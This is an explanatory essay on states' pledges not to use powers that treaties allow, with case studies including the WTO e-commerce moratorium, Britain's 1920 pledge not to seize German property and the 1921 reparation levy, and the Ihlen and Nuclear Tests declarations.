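# Pledges not to use a power that a treaty allows

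## Powers a treaty allows but does not require a state to use

Some treaty clauses require a state to act or to refrain from acting, while others give it a permissive power, which it may use but does not have to. Examples are the power to seize a debtor's property, restrict an export, veto a decision or leave the treaty. A state sometimes promises not to use such a power, either at all or in stated cases. This promise is a non-exercise pledge, and the state still holds the power after making it. The state that makes the pledge is the promisor, and the beneficiary is the state, company or person whom the promisor wants to rely on the pledge.

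In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to charge no customs duties on electronic transmissions, a category that includes software downloads, e-books, streamed films and video games, according to TechCentral's *WTO showdown looms over e-commerce tariff moratorium*. The members kept their power to tax imports but agreed not to use it in this field, usually for two years at a time. They renewed the agreement, known as the e-commerce moratorium, until a conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended in March 2026 without a renewal.

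### Duties and permissions

The verb usually shows whether a treaty clause creates a duty or a permission. The reparation annex of the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace with Germany, contains most of the variants in wording. The U.S. State Department's *Annex II (1 to 23)* prints it with notes on what governments later did. "Shall" normally marks a duty, as in the rule that the Reparation Commission, the Allied body that fixed and collected Germany's debt, "shall consider the claims". "May" marks a permission, such as the Commission's power to accept ships, shares or foreign currency in place of gold. "Shall have the right" also creates only a permission, despite the "shall". Allied states without a regular seat had the right to appoint a delegate while the Commission examined their claims, but they could choose not to send one without breaching the treaty.

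A single treaty provision can also give one state a permission and another a duty. Under a paragraph that the governments added in 1921, Germany had to supply whatever material and labour an Allied power, with the Commission's approval, required for reconstruction. The Allied powers did not have to ask for anything. Only a state that holds a permission can pledge not to use it, so France could have promised never to ask, but Germany would have been announcing a breach if it had promised never to supply.

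### Three kinds of permissive power

A treaty can give a state a power that it would otherwise lack or could use only by wronging someone. For example, paragraph 18 of the Versailles annex gave the Allies the right to take economic reprisals if Germany deliberately defaulted, and Germany agreed not to regard those reprisals as acts of war.

A treaty can also restrict a state but preserve part of its earlier freedom through an exception. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) has a security exception for measures that protect a member's essential security interests. A member already had the power to block exports before it joined, and it can still do so where the exception applies. Silence in a treaty has much the same effect, since a state keeps any freedom it has not agreed to give up.

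A treaty can also let a state leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let either superpower withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Some exit powers only let a state leave a single body. A government could quit the Reparation Commission on twelve months' notice, provided that it confirmed the notice in the sixth month. A promise not to leave a treaty has a wider effect than it seems to, because a state's other duties under the treaty generally last only as long as it remains a party.

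The wording of a pledge not to use a power depends partly on where the power came from. If a treaty granted the power, the pledge can cite the relevant paragraph and adopt its limits. A freedom that states already had and the treaty merely preserved often has no paragraph of its own, so the drafter must write a new description of the excluded act, and anything the description misses remains allowed.

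Most government power over AI is national power that treaties leave states free to use. Export controls, which forbid sending goods, software or technology to foreign persons without a licence, are one example. The United States' power over chip exports comes from a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and not from an AI treaty. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, names the act as the bureau's principal legal basis. A pledge about AI chips therefore limits the country's own freedom to act, because there is no treaty clause to suspend.

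### Waivers, suspensions, amendments and mere non-use

A waiver goes further than a pledge because a state that waives a right or a claim gives it up by a clear statement and can no longer rely on it, whereas a state that makes a pledge keeps its power and only promises not to use it. The King of Jordan made a waiver when he dropped his country's claims to the West Bank in a speech in July 1988. France made a promise about its future conduct when it announced in 1974 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The International Law Commission (2006), the UN body of lawyers that works on codifying international law, discusses both as unilateral declarations, which are public statements that can bind the state making them if they show an intention to be bound. The Commission's rapporteur still distinguished between the two, and a United Nations summary of his reports lists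 acts by which states assume obligations separately from acts by which a state waives a right or a legal claim.

Newspapers use the word "waiver" more loosely. China introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025, widened them greatly that October and then put the new controls on hold. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the hold as both a "suspension" and a set of "waivers" due to expire. A waiver in the legal sense does not expire. The hold, which China extended by two months in November 2026, is a suspension because it puts the controls out of effect for a stated time, after which they return unless someone acts.

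A suspension differs from a pledge in that it ends automatically unless the government renews it, whereas breaking a pledge requires the government to act. The American half of the same bargain is an example. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions on certain listed foreign entities to their affiliates. In November it suspended the rule for a year, and when the year ran out it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the Bureau then does nothing, the restrictions take effect. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) warns exporters that the suspension is not a repeal and that the Bureau can reinstate the rule without further notice.

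A pledge with an end date can lapse without any state using the power. When the WTO moratorium ran out on 30 March 2026, no duty took effect automatically, because each member would still have to decide to impose one, as Hürriyet Daily News pointed out in *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* (2026). By July, Ambey (2026), in *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses*, saw little indication that countries were rushing to do so. Members are now simply not using the power. Traders still pay no duty, but they no longer have the members' collective promise that this will continue. The moratorium was still lapsed when a later meeting of the WTO's General Council closed, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

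Not using a power can sometimes have legal effect. The International Law Commission accepts that informal conduct, and in certain situations even silence, can bind a state if others may reasonably rely on it. But a commitment is hard to prove when the beneficiary's best evidence is that the other state has habitually not used the power.

Finally, an amendment changes the treaty itself and so needs the other parties' consent. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 (FCDO 1980) has separate articles for amending a treaty and for modifying it between certain parties only. Amending the Versailles annex required unanimity among the governments represented on the Reparation Commission. In August 1924 they used that procedure to add a right of appeal to three independent arbitrators, open to any member who had taken part in a majority decision on whether Germany was in default. A government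 that later wanted to undo the change would have needed everyone's consent. By contrast, one government can make a pledge quickly and without consulting anyone, which explains much of the pledge's attraction and much of the suspicion it meets.

### Binding, credible, durable

A pledge is binding if it creates a legal obligation, even one that nobody can enforce. It is credible if it gives the beneficiary good reason to expect that the promisor will keep it. It is durable if it is likely to survive a crisis, a change of government or a change in the promisor's interests. Making a pledge binding does not by itself make it credible or durable.

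The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule is a fair example of a promise that is credible but neither binding nor durable. According to Crowell & Moring, Washington agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for Beijing suspending its restrictions on rare earths. In November 2026 an exporter had good reason to expect the American suspension to last until January, since bringing the rule back early would have put rare earth supplies at risk. But the Bureau's published rule does not mention China or create any obligation towards it, and the suspension had only two months left to run.

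The WTO moratorium had more legal force. Ambey writes that any member is now legally free to impose duties, which implies that members were not free before. Traders could also count on the moratorium from one conference to the next. Its weakness was that it had to be renewed, which Ambey counts as happening eleven times in 27 years. The WTO decides by consensus, so any member could block a renewal over another issue. Brazil did this in Yaoundé, in protest at the lack of progress on agriculture. The moratorium had already lapsed once, at the Seattle conference of 1999, and members took two years to restore it.

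A pledge can also be legally binding without being credible. Suppose a foreign minister publicly pledges, in exact legal terms, not to use a power, a week before her party loses an election to opponents who have vowed to use it. Her declaration may well bind the state, but no prudent investor would build a factory relying on it, because the next government would probably use the power anyway.

### Why states promise, and why the promise is hard to believe

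Even an unused power can lose a state business without its knowledge, because firms that fear a duty, a seizure or a cut in supply invest less or look for other partners. The WTO's members adopted the moratorium to encourage digital trade in its early years, and those with large digital economies later wanted it made permanent for the sake of predictability. Short promises provide less predictability. Ashish Aggarwal of Nasscom, the Indian software industry's association, told Ambey that he saw little reason for two-year extensions and that six years would suit investment and product development better. Sometimes a state wants the beneficiary to rely on its pledge for a particular purpose, such as keeping money or equipment within the state's reach. In other cases, as between Washington and Beijing, it wants a concession in return.

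Governments also weigh the revenue they might lose by making such a pledge. TechCentral cites a UN estimate that the moratorium exposed developing countries to a potential loss of US$10 billion in tariff revenue in 2017. It also cites an OECD study that found sales taxes on imported digital services could largely make up for the loss. India opposed the moratorium for years on revenue grounds, but in Yaoundé it supported an extension to 2030, with conditions. By then it had become one of the five largest exporters of digitally delivered services, and Ambey suggests this may explain the change.

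The basic difficulty is that a permissive power is worth most to its holder in an emergency, when the beneficiary most needs the pledge kept. A state that acts on its interests keeps its pledge as long as it would lose more by breaking its word than it would gain by using the power. On most days it would gain almost nothing, so even a weak pledge holds. In a war, a debt default or a trade dispute, the potential gain rises sharply, often because the beneficiary has become easier to hurt.

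Twenty years without a breach therefore show only that *C* was larger than a small number. If few WTO members want to tax downloads now that they may, then for much of its life the moratorium probably ruled out something few of them wanted to do. This inference is uncertain, because fear of retaliation may also be holding them back. The moratorium's long record is weak evidence of whether states would keep a pledge not to do something more tempting, such as cutting off a rival's supply of chips.

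A drafter can try to raise *C* or add an emergency exception to the pledge. The exception makes the pledge easier to keep, but it may also remove the protection at the times the beneficiary wanted it for.

### Five questions for judging a pledge

1. Which act does the pledge exclude? The answer has to cover what remains open, because a promisor can often turn to a substitute measure, a different act outside the pledge that does the beneficiary much the same harm. A state that has promised not to seize a company's property may still freeze its bank account.

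2. What legal form does the pledge have? A speech, a note to one government, a treaty amendment and a stay in a domestic regulation create different obligations, or none. Vague wording favours the promisor: the International Law Commission requires clear and specific terms in a unilateral declaration and reads any doubt about its scope restrictively.

3. Who at home can reverse it? An under secretary signed the latest extension of the Affiliates Rule suspension, and the statute spared his office any prior notice or public comment.

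4. What does breach cost, and who would impose the cost? For the United States in November 2026 the answer was China, through rare earths.

5. How have similar pledges fared? The cases that count are those in which the promisor came to have a strong reason to use the power.

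## The British pledge of 1920 not to seize German property

In October 1920 Britain promised not to use its power under the Treaty of Versailles to seize private German property if Germany voluntarily defaulted on reparations. Germany's default tested that promise within five months. The power came from paragraph 18 of the reparation annex (Annex II to Part VIII of the treaty), which allowed "economic and financial prohibitions and reprisals" and any other measures that "the respective Governments" thought necessary in response to "voluntary default" by Germany. The paragraph does not mention property, but the British government interpreted its general wording to include a right to seize private property. A German merchant with money in a London bank could therefore lose it because of a decision by the German government.

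The *Board of Trade Journal*, a departmental publication, announced on 21 October that Britain had told the German government it did "not intend to exercise" its rights under paragraph 18 to seize the property of German nationals in the United Kingdom. The text of the announcement appears in the New Zealand House of Representatives' *Liability of German Property in the United Kingdom to Seizure* (1921).

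The notice also mentioned a second power, under Article 297 of the treaty, which let the Allies sell off any German property that was in their territory when the treaty came into force, whether or not Germany defaulted. Britain had already exempted property acquired since 12 July 1919, when a general licence reopened trade with Germany. That newer property was still exposed to seizure under paragraph 18, and the October pledge removed that risk.

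### What Chamberlain told the Commons

Austen Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, explained the pledge to the House of Commons on 28 October. His short statement in Hansard (1920), the official record of parliamentary debates, carefully describes what Britain had given up.

He began by denying that Britain had renounced its right to act under paragraph 18. The government, he said, had "merely declared" that seizing German property in Britain would not be among the measures it might take. Britain had thus pledged not to use the power but had not waived it, though others soon confused the two. A week later, according to Hansard (1920), the MP A. T. Davies asked by whose authority the paragraph had been "waived". The Wanganui Herald's *Britain and Germany* (1920), a cable from London, called the decision a "renunciation".

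The pledge ruled out only seizing German property. If Germany defaulted, Britain could still ban German imports, tax them, or restrict dealings with German firms.

Chamberlain then said that the pledge covered bank balances, goods in British ships, and goods sent to Britain for sale. It applied whether the property was in the United Kingdom or only under its control.

The published notice put no time limit on the promise about paragraph 18. Chamberlain stated one only when Colonel Greig asked whether the pledge applied just to German property that had arrived since the signing of the peace, or also to property already in British hands. Chamberlain answered that it referred "only to the property which has come here since". The starting date was still not entirely clear. Greig spoke of the signing, in June 1919, while the notice gave 12 July 1919 for the Article 297 exemption. The Spectator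 (1920) reported that the pledge covered property brought in since ratification, which came months later. Probably few owners had goods that arrived between those dates, but those who did could not have been sure whether the pledge protected them.

Owners of older property got much less. In an agreement of 31 December 1920, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Amended Agreement between the British and German Governments respecting Article 297* (1921), Britain offered to release furniture, personal belongings and tools of trade worth up to £500 to owners with incomes of no more than £400 a year. Other Germans could ask to bid at the auction of their own possessions.

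Chamberlain argued that Britain did not need the Allies' consent, because the paragraph left the choice of measures "to the respective Governments". He thought it undesirable even to ask, because sharing the decision would have limited Britain's own freedom and looked like an attempt to dictate to the others. He said Britain had immediately told the other powers and the Reparation Commission as a courtesy. Four days later, he admitted that the message had not arrived as quickly as it should have, and that a quicker one would have prevented much of the misunderstanding in France (Hansard, 1920).

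MPs also complained that a trade journal had carried the news a week before they heard it. Chamberlain replied that the House had been in recess and that "no important question of policy was involved", although he wanted foreign bankers to take the promise seriously.

### A threat that defeated itself

Chamberlain said that neither German representations nor concern for German interests had influenced the decision. The government had hoped to settle the matter with the Allies at the Spa conference or at a later one in Geneva. When the Geneva meeting was postponed, the government decided that it could no longer accept the harm caused by a threat that brought it no benefit.

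His argument starts with the owner of the property. A German exporter who sold goods in London could leave the proceeds in a British bank or move them to a neutral country. If Britain might seize the balance at any time, the neutral country was safer. Even an exporter who thought a default unlikely had reason to move the money, since moving it cost him little and leaving it risked losing everything. Other owners reasoned in the same way, so balances and business left London or never arrived, even without a default. If Germany then defaulted and Britain used paragraph 18, there would be, in Chamberlain's words, "no appreciable property to seize".

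The threat was also aimed at the wrong people, since seizure would have hurt merchants and depositors, while the German government would decide whether to default. The Spectator doubted that fear of losses to German merchants would make the government keep its word. Chamberlain had better evidence for this doubt, because some German newspapers were campaigning for their government to hand these assets to the Reparation Commission to punish the owners for sending money abroad. A government under that pressure would probably not have done much to protect the assets.

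Chamberlain gave no figure for the business London had lost, so his argument rests on how owners would be expected to behave. It is still persuasive, and it did much to make the pledge believable. British goodwill toward Germany was scarce in 1920. One MP asked how the government could grant Germany a concession after Germans had deliberately destroyed ships and airships owed to the Allies. But a German banker did not have to trust British goodwill, only to believe that London wanted deposits. He could check Chamberlain's reasoning against his own conduct, because he was one of the people keeping money elsewhere. Chamberlain also insisted that he was doing Germany no favour. He presumably meant this for his critics at home, but it would also have reassured German depositors.

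However, the argument explains why Britain should make the promise better than why it should keep it, a weakness Chamberlain did not discuss. Seizure was pointless because the threat of it had emptied the accounts. Once owners believed the pledge and brought their money back, there would be something to seize again. Britain's main reason for restraint would then be future business, since a single seizure would send the balances abroad and they might not return for years. That is a strong reason for a financial centre, but it could weaken if a government needed money badly enough.

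### The levy of March 1921

By March 1921 the Allies considered Germany to be in default, and talks in London had failed. The Allies occupied several more German towns and agreed to collect part of the price of German exports. Britain's measure for collecting this money was the German Reparation (Recovery) Bill, which Chamberlain presented to the Commons on 14 March (Hansard, 1921).

Anyone who imported German goods was to pay half their value to the British Customs and the other half to the German seller. The seller received a Treasury receipt for the half paid to Customs, which the German government was supposed to redeem in marks. If it did, the seller lost nothing and Germany paid reparations through ordinary trade, but if it refused, the levy penalized German exports. Chamberlain denied that the levy was a tax.

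The MP Horatio Bottomley, who moved the rejection of the Bill, calculated that a refusal would leave an exporter £300 out of pocket on a shipment worth £1,000, of which £200 was profit. The exporter would receive £500 for goods that had cost him £800.

Like Bottomley, exporters saw this, and some refused to deliver until the British buyer paid the full price. The Act counted the levy as part of the value of the goods, so an importer who paid £100 in cash to a German had to pay another £100 to the Customs, as Sir Philip Lloyd-Greame confirmed for the Board of Trade in Hansard. He argued that consumers would not necessarily suffer, since they seldom got the benefit of low German prices, and that buyers could go to other suppliers.

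Germany accepted the Allied payment terms on 11 May, and on 20 May Britain fixed the levy at 26 per cent, according to *The reparation problem, 1918-1924*. The levy raised little at first. According to Hansard, when an MP asked how much of the first £19,000 had come from Germany, the Treasury replied that, as far as it knew, the German government had not yet reimbursed any exporters. Another MP concluded that British subjects had paid the £19,000.

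Germany began to reimburse its exporters, and the levy then worked much as its designers had intended. Winston Churchill, Chancellor by 1925, gave the example of a £100 piano from Berlin. The English merchant paid £74 to the seller and £26 to the Customs, and the seller recovered the £26 in Germany in German currency. Churchill said the levy had by then raised over £25 million (Hansard, 1925). During the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, which began in 1923, the German government stopped reimbursing exporters for a time, and the burden moved back towards British importers and consumers. The Labour government of 1924 responded by cutting the rate to 5 per cent until Germany resumed payment.

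The Act's title, which an MP read out in the debate on that cut in Hansard (1924), gives its legal basis in broad terms. Part of the purchase price of German goods was to go "towards the discharge of the obligations of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles". Chamberlain defended the Bill as an economic penalty for an economic default, which is close to the language of paragraph 18. But Britain hardly needed the paragraph to charge importers. Colonel Wedgwood, an opponent of the Bill, pointed out that Parliament could put a tariff on German goods in any Budget. The treaty was more useful in preventing retaliation. When one member warned that Germany could pass the same law against British exporters, he was told the treaty forbade it. Few MPs doubted that the levy was lawful. The Spectator (1921) reported that Lord Robert Cecil called it entirely in accord with the treaty and that only fifteen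 members voted against the third reading.

### Whether the levy broke the pledge

Chamberlain himself raised the suggestion, made in the House and echoed outside it, that the Bill went back on the October promise. He called this a misapprehension and told MPs, "When we make a pledge, we keep it." He said that Britain would not seize German goods and that German nationals could use their balances in British banks as freely as before. He was now calling the promise a pledge, though in October the government had "merely declared" it.

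A German exporter could fairly have argued that the levy broke the pledge. The October notice expressly protected goods sent to Britain for sale, and the levy took half of what those goods sold for. The government could reply that it was taking money from the British buyer, not property from the German, but the buyer owed that money to the German, and a debt is a form of property. A bank balance is also a debt, owed by the bank to its customer, and the pledge covered bank balances by name. On this view, Britain was diverting German property into its own Treasury because Germany had defaulted, which it had promised not to do.

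The case against a breach is stronger, mainly because the levy spared people who had already relied on the pledge. Asked about unsold German stocks already in the country, Lloyd-Greame said that the levy applied only to goods imported after 31 March 1921 (Hansard, 1921). Goods that arrived before 15 April were also exempt if the buyer had contracted for them before 8 March (Hansard, 1921). A German who already had toys in a London warehouse kept them and could still receive their full price. An exporter who had not yet shipped could raise his price, sell elsewhere or keep his goods at home. Seizure is different because it takes property that the owner can no longer move. Chamberlain had also said in October that other measures under paragraph 18 remained open, so he had not hidden the possibility.

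The pledge therefore did not cover the levy. For exporters of goods, the levy still acted as a substitute for seizure, since it responded to the same default and could cost them half the price of every later shipment. Depositors, whose money Chamberlain had most wanted to attract, fared better because Britain kept its promise to them.

In October the government would not tolerate a threat that drove business away from London, but by March Chamberlain accepted "some disturbance and impediment to trade" in order to make Germany pay. Hilton Young, who later joined the Treasury, warned that the Bill would push German trade towards Britain's competitors. The government's position had changed because seizure was expected to raise almost nothing, whereas Chamberlain believed that the levy, with German co-operation, could collect the British Empire's whole share of the fixed annual payments that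 the Allies had proposed.

This also limits what one can learn from Britain keeping its word. The government was in an open dispute with a defaulting debtor and under pressure at home to make Germany pay, yet it did not seize the bank accounts, which counts in the pledge's favour. But it had a more lucrative measure available that left those accounts untouched. If the October pledge had also covered the proceeds of future sales, keeping it in March would have cost Britain far more, and it is much less certain that Chamberlain would have made the same speech.

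### The dominions, the Allies and the later settlements

The pledge applied to property in the United Kingdom or under its control, and did not commit the self-governing dominions. New Zealand's parliament received the text in 1921, in a paper that contained only the British notice and Chamberlain's statement, with no promise by New Zealand. The December 1920 agreement on older property excluded every part of the Empire outside the United Kingdom, with an option for India, and New Zealand joined it separately the following October. The dominions also made their own decisions on the levy. Hansard (1921) records Lloyd George, the prime minister, saying that by early April 1921 only Newfoundland had introduced or passed a similar law.

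In the Commons on 1 November 1920, Captain Coote raised the nearest parallel among the Allies, suggesting that France had done "precisely the same thing" with Bulgarian property in France. Chamberlain replied that it was not precisely the same and declined to base his case on it. He had not consulted the Allies, and his pledge did not protect German money in Paris, which depended on the French government.

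The other Allies were slow to copy the levy too. Belgium's parliament and the French Chamber passed similar laws, and Italy, Japan and several others began to do so, according to Hansard's *German Reparation*. But a minister told MPs on 20 April 1921 that the British law was still the only one in operation (Hansard, 1921). When Lloyd George was asked to suspend it until the others had done the same, he answered, "We must look after our own interests."

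Paragraph 18 remained in force after the first big revision of the reparation terms. The payment schedule that Germany accepted in May 1921 stated that it did not modify the treaty's enforcement provisions. The 1924 settlement, which introduced the Dawes Plan for German payments, made the paragraph harder to trigger because findings of default could now be appealed to arbitrators.

Under the Dawes Plan, German exporters were reimbursed for the levy out of Germany's annual payments. Britain could draw only its agreed share of those payments, and by 1925 the levy was bringing in more than that. Germany also disliked the method. The two governments agreed that about 800 large German exporters would instead deliver sterling to the German central bank, with a reserve of £500,000 in case they fell short. Parliament then suspended the working sections of the 1921 Act from 10 April 1925 but did not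 repeal them. Churchill promised to give the new system a fair trial and to hold a "frank and friendly discussion" if it disappointed. If that discussion failed, Britain could bring the levy back.

Britain also kept its right to seize wartime German property when it gave up using that right. In an agreement printed in the UK Treaty Series (1930), it undertook to release German property that it had taken under the treaty but not yet sold. The agreement did not concern the power in paragraph 18, but its second article drew the same distinction that Chamberlain had drawn ten years earlier. The owners would get their property back, but there would be "no abrogation or modification of the right to seize".

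## Choosing a legal form that binds

Britain announced its 1920 pledge in a trade journal and defended it in a speech, but put its promises about older German property into signed agreements. A drafter today has those options and a few others. The table lists them, starting with the one a promisor can most easily undo alone.

| Form | What creates the obligation | Who can rely on it | How it ends |
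|---|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Usually nothing, though it may count as one of a series of statements that together bind | Usually nobody, in law | When the government changes its policy |
| Unilateral declaration | The promisor's intention to bind itself, shown in clear words | The states it addresses, or all states | By its own terms, or by a withdrawal that is not arbitrary |
| Exchange of notes | Both states' agreement that the notes shall bind them | The two states | By its own terms, by consent, or on notice where treaty law allows |
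| Agreed interpretation | The parties' agreement on what the treaty means | All parties to the treaty | By a new agreement among them |
| Separate treaty between some parties | The consent of those parties | Those parties only | By its own terms, by consent, or on notice where treaty law allows |
| Amendment | Consent under the treaty's amending procedure | Every party that accepts it | By another amendment, or with the treaty itself |

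A declaration can bind a state as fully as a treaty can. The forms lower in the table are stronger mainly because the pledging state needs other states' consent to make them and usually to change them.

An exchange of notes is often the quickest way to make a treaty. Normally one state proposes a text and the other accepts by sending back the identical text. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access* (2018), a case before the International Court of Justice (the UN court for disputes between states), landlocked Bolivia claimed that Chile had bound itself to negotiate Bolivian access to the Pacific, partly through notes of June 1950. The two notes differed in wording and did not mention their legal effect, so the Court found that they did not form an agreement. One sentence stating that the notes together constitute an agreement would have avoided that part of the dispute.

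Signed minutes of a meeting can also be a treaty if they list commitments rather than merely summarise a discussion. The minutes of a 1920 meeting between Bolivia and Chile did not meet this condition. They also recorded a statement by Bolivia's foreign minister that the declarations made there created no rights or obligations.

An agreed interpretation is suitable when the extent of a power is unclear. Paragraph 18 of the Versailles annex did not mention property, and the parties could have agreed that it gave no right to seize any. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take such an agreement into account. Such an agreement is not strictly a pledge, because it establishes that the power never existed. If a clause grants the power in plain words, the parties need an amendment instead.

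Article 41 of the Convention lets some parties modify a treaty between themselves if the treaty does not forbid it, the other parties lose no rights, and the change does not defeat the treaty's purpose. A non-exercise pledge usually meets these conditions easily, because the promisor is giving up a power of its own. It might fail them if the other parties rely on the promisor to use the power, for example in joint sanctions.

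### The Ihlen Declaration

The law on unilateral declarations owes much to an oral statement by Nils Claus Ihlen, Norway's foreign minister, in July 1919. A Danish diplomat had told him that month that Denmark would not oppose Norwegian sovereignty over Spitsbergen, and that he hoped Norway would not object to Denmark extending its interests to the whole of Greenland. Ihlen answered on 22 July that his government "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question".

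Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland in 1931, and Denmark took it to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court. In 1933 the judges held that Ihlen's answer bound Norway, which therefore could not contest Danish sovereignty over Greenland or occupy any of it. *Eighth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2005) quotes the three facts they relied on: a foreign minister had spoken for his government, he was answering another state's representative, and the question fell within his province.

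Lawyers still disagree about whether Ihlen's answer was unilateral. Lord McNair, a British authority on treaties, saw an informal agreement, since Denmark had offered its own restraint over Spitsbergen. This argument helps a beneficiary, because a promise given in exchange for something is easier to prove when the exchange explains why the state would have wanted to bind itself.

### France's nuclear tests

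France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in most years from 1966 to 1972. In January 1973 Australia asked for a formal assurance that the tests would stop. France gave none, and in May Australia and New Zealand each brought a case to the International Court of Justice. France did not appear. In an interim order, the Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory. France then held two more series of tests.

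On 8 June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would "be in a position to pass on to the stage of underground explosions" after that summer's tests. Australia's Attorney-General told the Court that this was not a "firm, explicit and binding undertaking", since a country able to test underground can still test in the air. Over the next four months the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last, and his foreign and defence ministers made similar statements. As late as 26 September the Attorney-General told the Australian Senate that, in legal terms, Australia had nothing to protect it.

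The Court disagreed in December. It treated the French statements as a whole, held that they bound France towards all states, and concluded that Australia's claim no longer had any object. The vote was nine to six, according to the case summary *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v France)*. The Court did not reopen the hearings to ask about the later statements, reasoning that Australia had already commented on the matter in court and in public (International Court of Justice, 1974). In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and two other judges objected that Australia had mainly wanted a ruling that the tests were illegal, which a French promise to stop did not provide.

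It was odd that the Court found a binding pledge when the beneficiary denied having one and the promisor was absent. The finding also spared the judges from ruling on whether a nuclear power's tests were legal. A drafter should not expect another court to find a binding pledge in a set of press statements.

France promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere, and it moved its tests underground, as its June announcement had indicated. When France announced a new series of tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case, relying on a passage in the 1974 judgment that allowed this if the basis of the judgment were affected. The Court refused because that basis was the promise about atmospheric tests, which France had not resumed. Australia and four Pacific island states also complained, but the text of the promise gave them no basis for challenging underground tests.

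### When courts found no promise

A chamber of the International Court was stricter in its 1986 Frontier Dispute judgment. In 1975, during a frontier dispute with what is now Burkina Faso, Mali's president had told a news agency that his government would accept an African mediation commission's decision, even if the commission drew the frontier through Mali's capital. The chamber held that he had not bound Mali, because the two neighbours could have accepted the commission's decision in advance by an ordinary reciprocal agreement and had not done so. France was in a different position in 1974, because it could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful. If a government could easily sign a treaty but gives an interview instead, judges may therefore infer that it did not want to be bound.

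Bolivia had far more statements and documents to cite than Burkina Faso. Chile had repeatedly expressed willingness to negotiate, and in 1975 the two presidents signed a declaration at Charaña promising to "continue the dialogue" on vital issues, including Bolivia's lack of a coast. The International Court of Justice considered the declaration a political document, full of phrases about fraternity and cordiality. A Chilean memorandum of 1926 mentioned granting Bolivia a strip of land and a port, but Chile had addressed it to the United States and did not accept any obligation in it. According to the Court's own summary, International Court of Justice (2018), Chile's unilateral statements also showed that it was willing to negotiate, but not that it had undertaken an obligation to do so.

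Courts demand clear words partly because a unilateral promise restricts one state's freedom without a bargain to show what the state meant. They also have to let governments speak freely. *Ninth report on unilateral acts of States* (Rodríguez Cedeño, 2006) records a warning by Alain Pellet, a member of the International Law Commission, that states must remain free to make political statements without fear of taking on legal commitments. If every expression of willingness created a duty, a government in Chile's position would have good reason to refuse to discuss the subject.

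### The Guiding Principles of 2006

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) condense these rulings, except the later Bolivian one, into ten rules. They are not a treaty, and much of their authority comes from those judgments. The Commission explained when it adopted them that they do not cover acts that international law expressly authorises a state to perform. A seizure under paragraph 18 would probably have been such an act, but the principles apply to a promise not to seize because it is an exercise of the state's general freedom.

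The promisor must intend to bind itself. Others infer that intention from the text, the circumstances and the reactions of other states, and those reactions can count against a pledge. In April 1995 the five recognised nuclear powers gave assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All except China reserved exceptions, such as for an attack in alliance with a nuclear power. Iran and Malaysia wanted a negotiated, legally binding instrument, and Pakistan wanted unconditional, binding guarantees. Rodríguez Cedeño concluded that the assurances appeared to be mainly political, and the Commission thought that their content justified the scepticism. The beneficiaries had good reason to ask for more, but their complaints became evidence that the assurances were not binding.

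Making a promise publicly helps to show that the state intends to be bound. A promise that concerns only two states can still bind if one makes it to the other in private, as Ihlen did. The promise can also be oral, but a beneficiary who accepts it in that form may later have to prove what the minister said.

Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind their country to a pledge by virtue of their office. Other ministers, and even some officials, can do so within their own field if the state has authorised them. The beneficiary of a trade ministry's pledge should therefore ask the pledging country's foreign minister to confirm it.

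National law may not give a minister the same authority that international law does. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister wrote to Venezuela that his government did not oppose Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later found invalid under Colombian law because he had lacked the power to make such a commitment, but Colombia did not challenge its validity towards Venezuela.

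The seventh principle, which requires clear terms and a narrow reading, also says that interpretation should start with the text, followed by the context and the circumstances. The Commission urges particular caution about declarations with no specific addressee, which is a good reason to name the beneficiary. Under the ninth principle, a declaration cannot impose duties on another state unless that state clearly accepts them. A promisor can make its pledge conditional on the beneficiary's conduct, but the condition alone does not oblige the beneficiary to meet it.

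### When a promisor can take a pledge back

In 1974 the Court held that France had not reserved an "arbitrary power of reconsideration". The tenth Guiding Principle generalizes this holding to bar any state from arbitrarily revoking a binding declaration. The Commission lists three considerations for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary, but the list is not exhaustive.

Whether a state is still bound depends first on the terms of its declaration. A promise for ten years ends after ten years, and one that depends on a condition can end when the condition does, without the state revoking either. If the terms don't cover revocation, a tribunal considers how far the beneficiaries have relied on the promise, since those who have changed their position may suffer if it is withdrawn, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. For changed circumstances, the Commission refers to the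 strict rule in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. That rule generally requires an unforeseen change that removes an essential basis of the commitment and radically transforms what remains to be done, so a change of minister would not be enough.

Suppose a state pledges, with no end date, to keep exporting a chemical, and a foreign company builds a plant that needs it. The state would be acting arbitrarily if it cancelled the pledge overnight to gain leverage in an unrelated dispute, but probably not if it cancelled with three years' notice after its only mine had flooded.

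Notice matters even though the Commission's list does not mention it. In a 1984 ruling that Rodríguez Cedeño discusses, the Court held that good faith appeared to require a reasonable time for withdrawal from declarations that accepted its jurisdiction for no fixed duration.

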